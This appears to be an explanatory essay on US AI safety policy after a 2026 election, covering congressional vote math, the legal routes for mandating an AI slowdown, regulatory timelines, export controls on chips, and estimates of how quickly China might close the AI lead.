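The new Congress may be more willing to act. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. If all of them supported a safety floor, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours sees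 better chances for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a requirement to secure models against theft before training stronger ones. Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills it has to pass anyway.

### Whether the government could act without a new law

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already, with little preparation, make companies slow down, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A reader replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or limits on capability. The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this law doesn't authorize peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct production, but Congress wrote it to increase output, and a court might reject its use to restrict data centers.

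The reader estimated that even a new statute would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, which the reader considers unusually fast. Once a statute passes, an agency typically spends another 12 to 24 months drafting a rule and answering public comments, and companies can sue when it finishes. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate coding sometime between 2027 and 2030, so a rule that takes this long could arrive too late.

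Other readers answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the White House has already pressured AI companies without a statute. The point about emergency laws is the stronger one, but such a law is likely to be crude unless someone has drafted a good one beforehand. Informal pressure is a weak basis for a minimum safety standard, since a company could challenge an informal order in court or ignore it when the president lost interest.

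Agencies can also act quickly when they already have authority. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of AI chips in other countries, and it took effect three days later, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule had long been delayed, which suggests the politics were harder than the procedure. A statute that set the safety share itself and gave auditors immediate access would leave less for an agency to decide.

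Some critics don't want the government to have this authority. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan would give regulators a kill switch and doesn't explain who would control the regulators. He also expects leading companies with large legal teams to write the rules to keep out competitors (Freedom Bunker). A fixed share or waiting period leaves regulators less room for favoritism than a risk ceiling does, but Amodei's proposal would still let an agency extend the wait. Congress could limit that power by setting a maximum extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

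### Whether China would take the lead

A US law would not bind Chinese companies, and many opponents argue that slowing American companies would hand China the lead. The size of the American lead is uncertain. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, while the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't learn from American models and methods.

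Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and copy techniques that American companies have proven. If American progress slows, they have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

For a rough estimate, suppose China is six months behind at the current American pace and would need 12 months to catch up if the US stood still. China's pace without new American work to copy is then half the current American pace. If the floors held American companies to 32% of their current pace, China would close the gap at about 18% of the current American pace and catch up after about 33 months. China would probably catch up sooner, because American companies would still produce some work to copy and Chinese companies' own AI systems could speed up their research. ChinaTalk, without doing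 this calculation, reaches the similar conclusion that limits on compute or AI labor would reduce the US lead but probably not end it.

The publication rule makes the tradeoff harder because Chinese companies could read the safety research, including any capability advances in it. That could make their systems safer, but it could also help the companies catch up. The AI Futures Project limits publication to safety work for this reason, and would consider making all AI research public only under an international agreement.

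Export controls could preserve more of the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The November rule could therefore slow China considerably, but ChinaTalk doubts the Commerce Department will enforce it. Better security also matters, since an American company that races ahead gains little over China if Chinese spies can steal the finished model.

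The AI Futures Project would also let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. It expects a slowdown by the US alone to gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. China might adopt similar rules because it wants safe AI too, although a US floor would not require it to.
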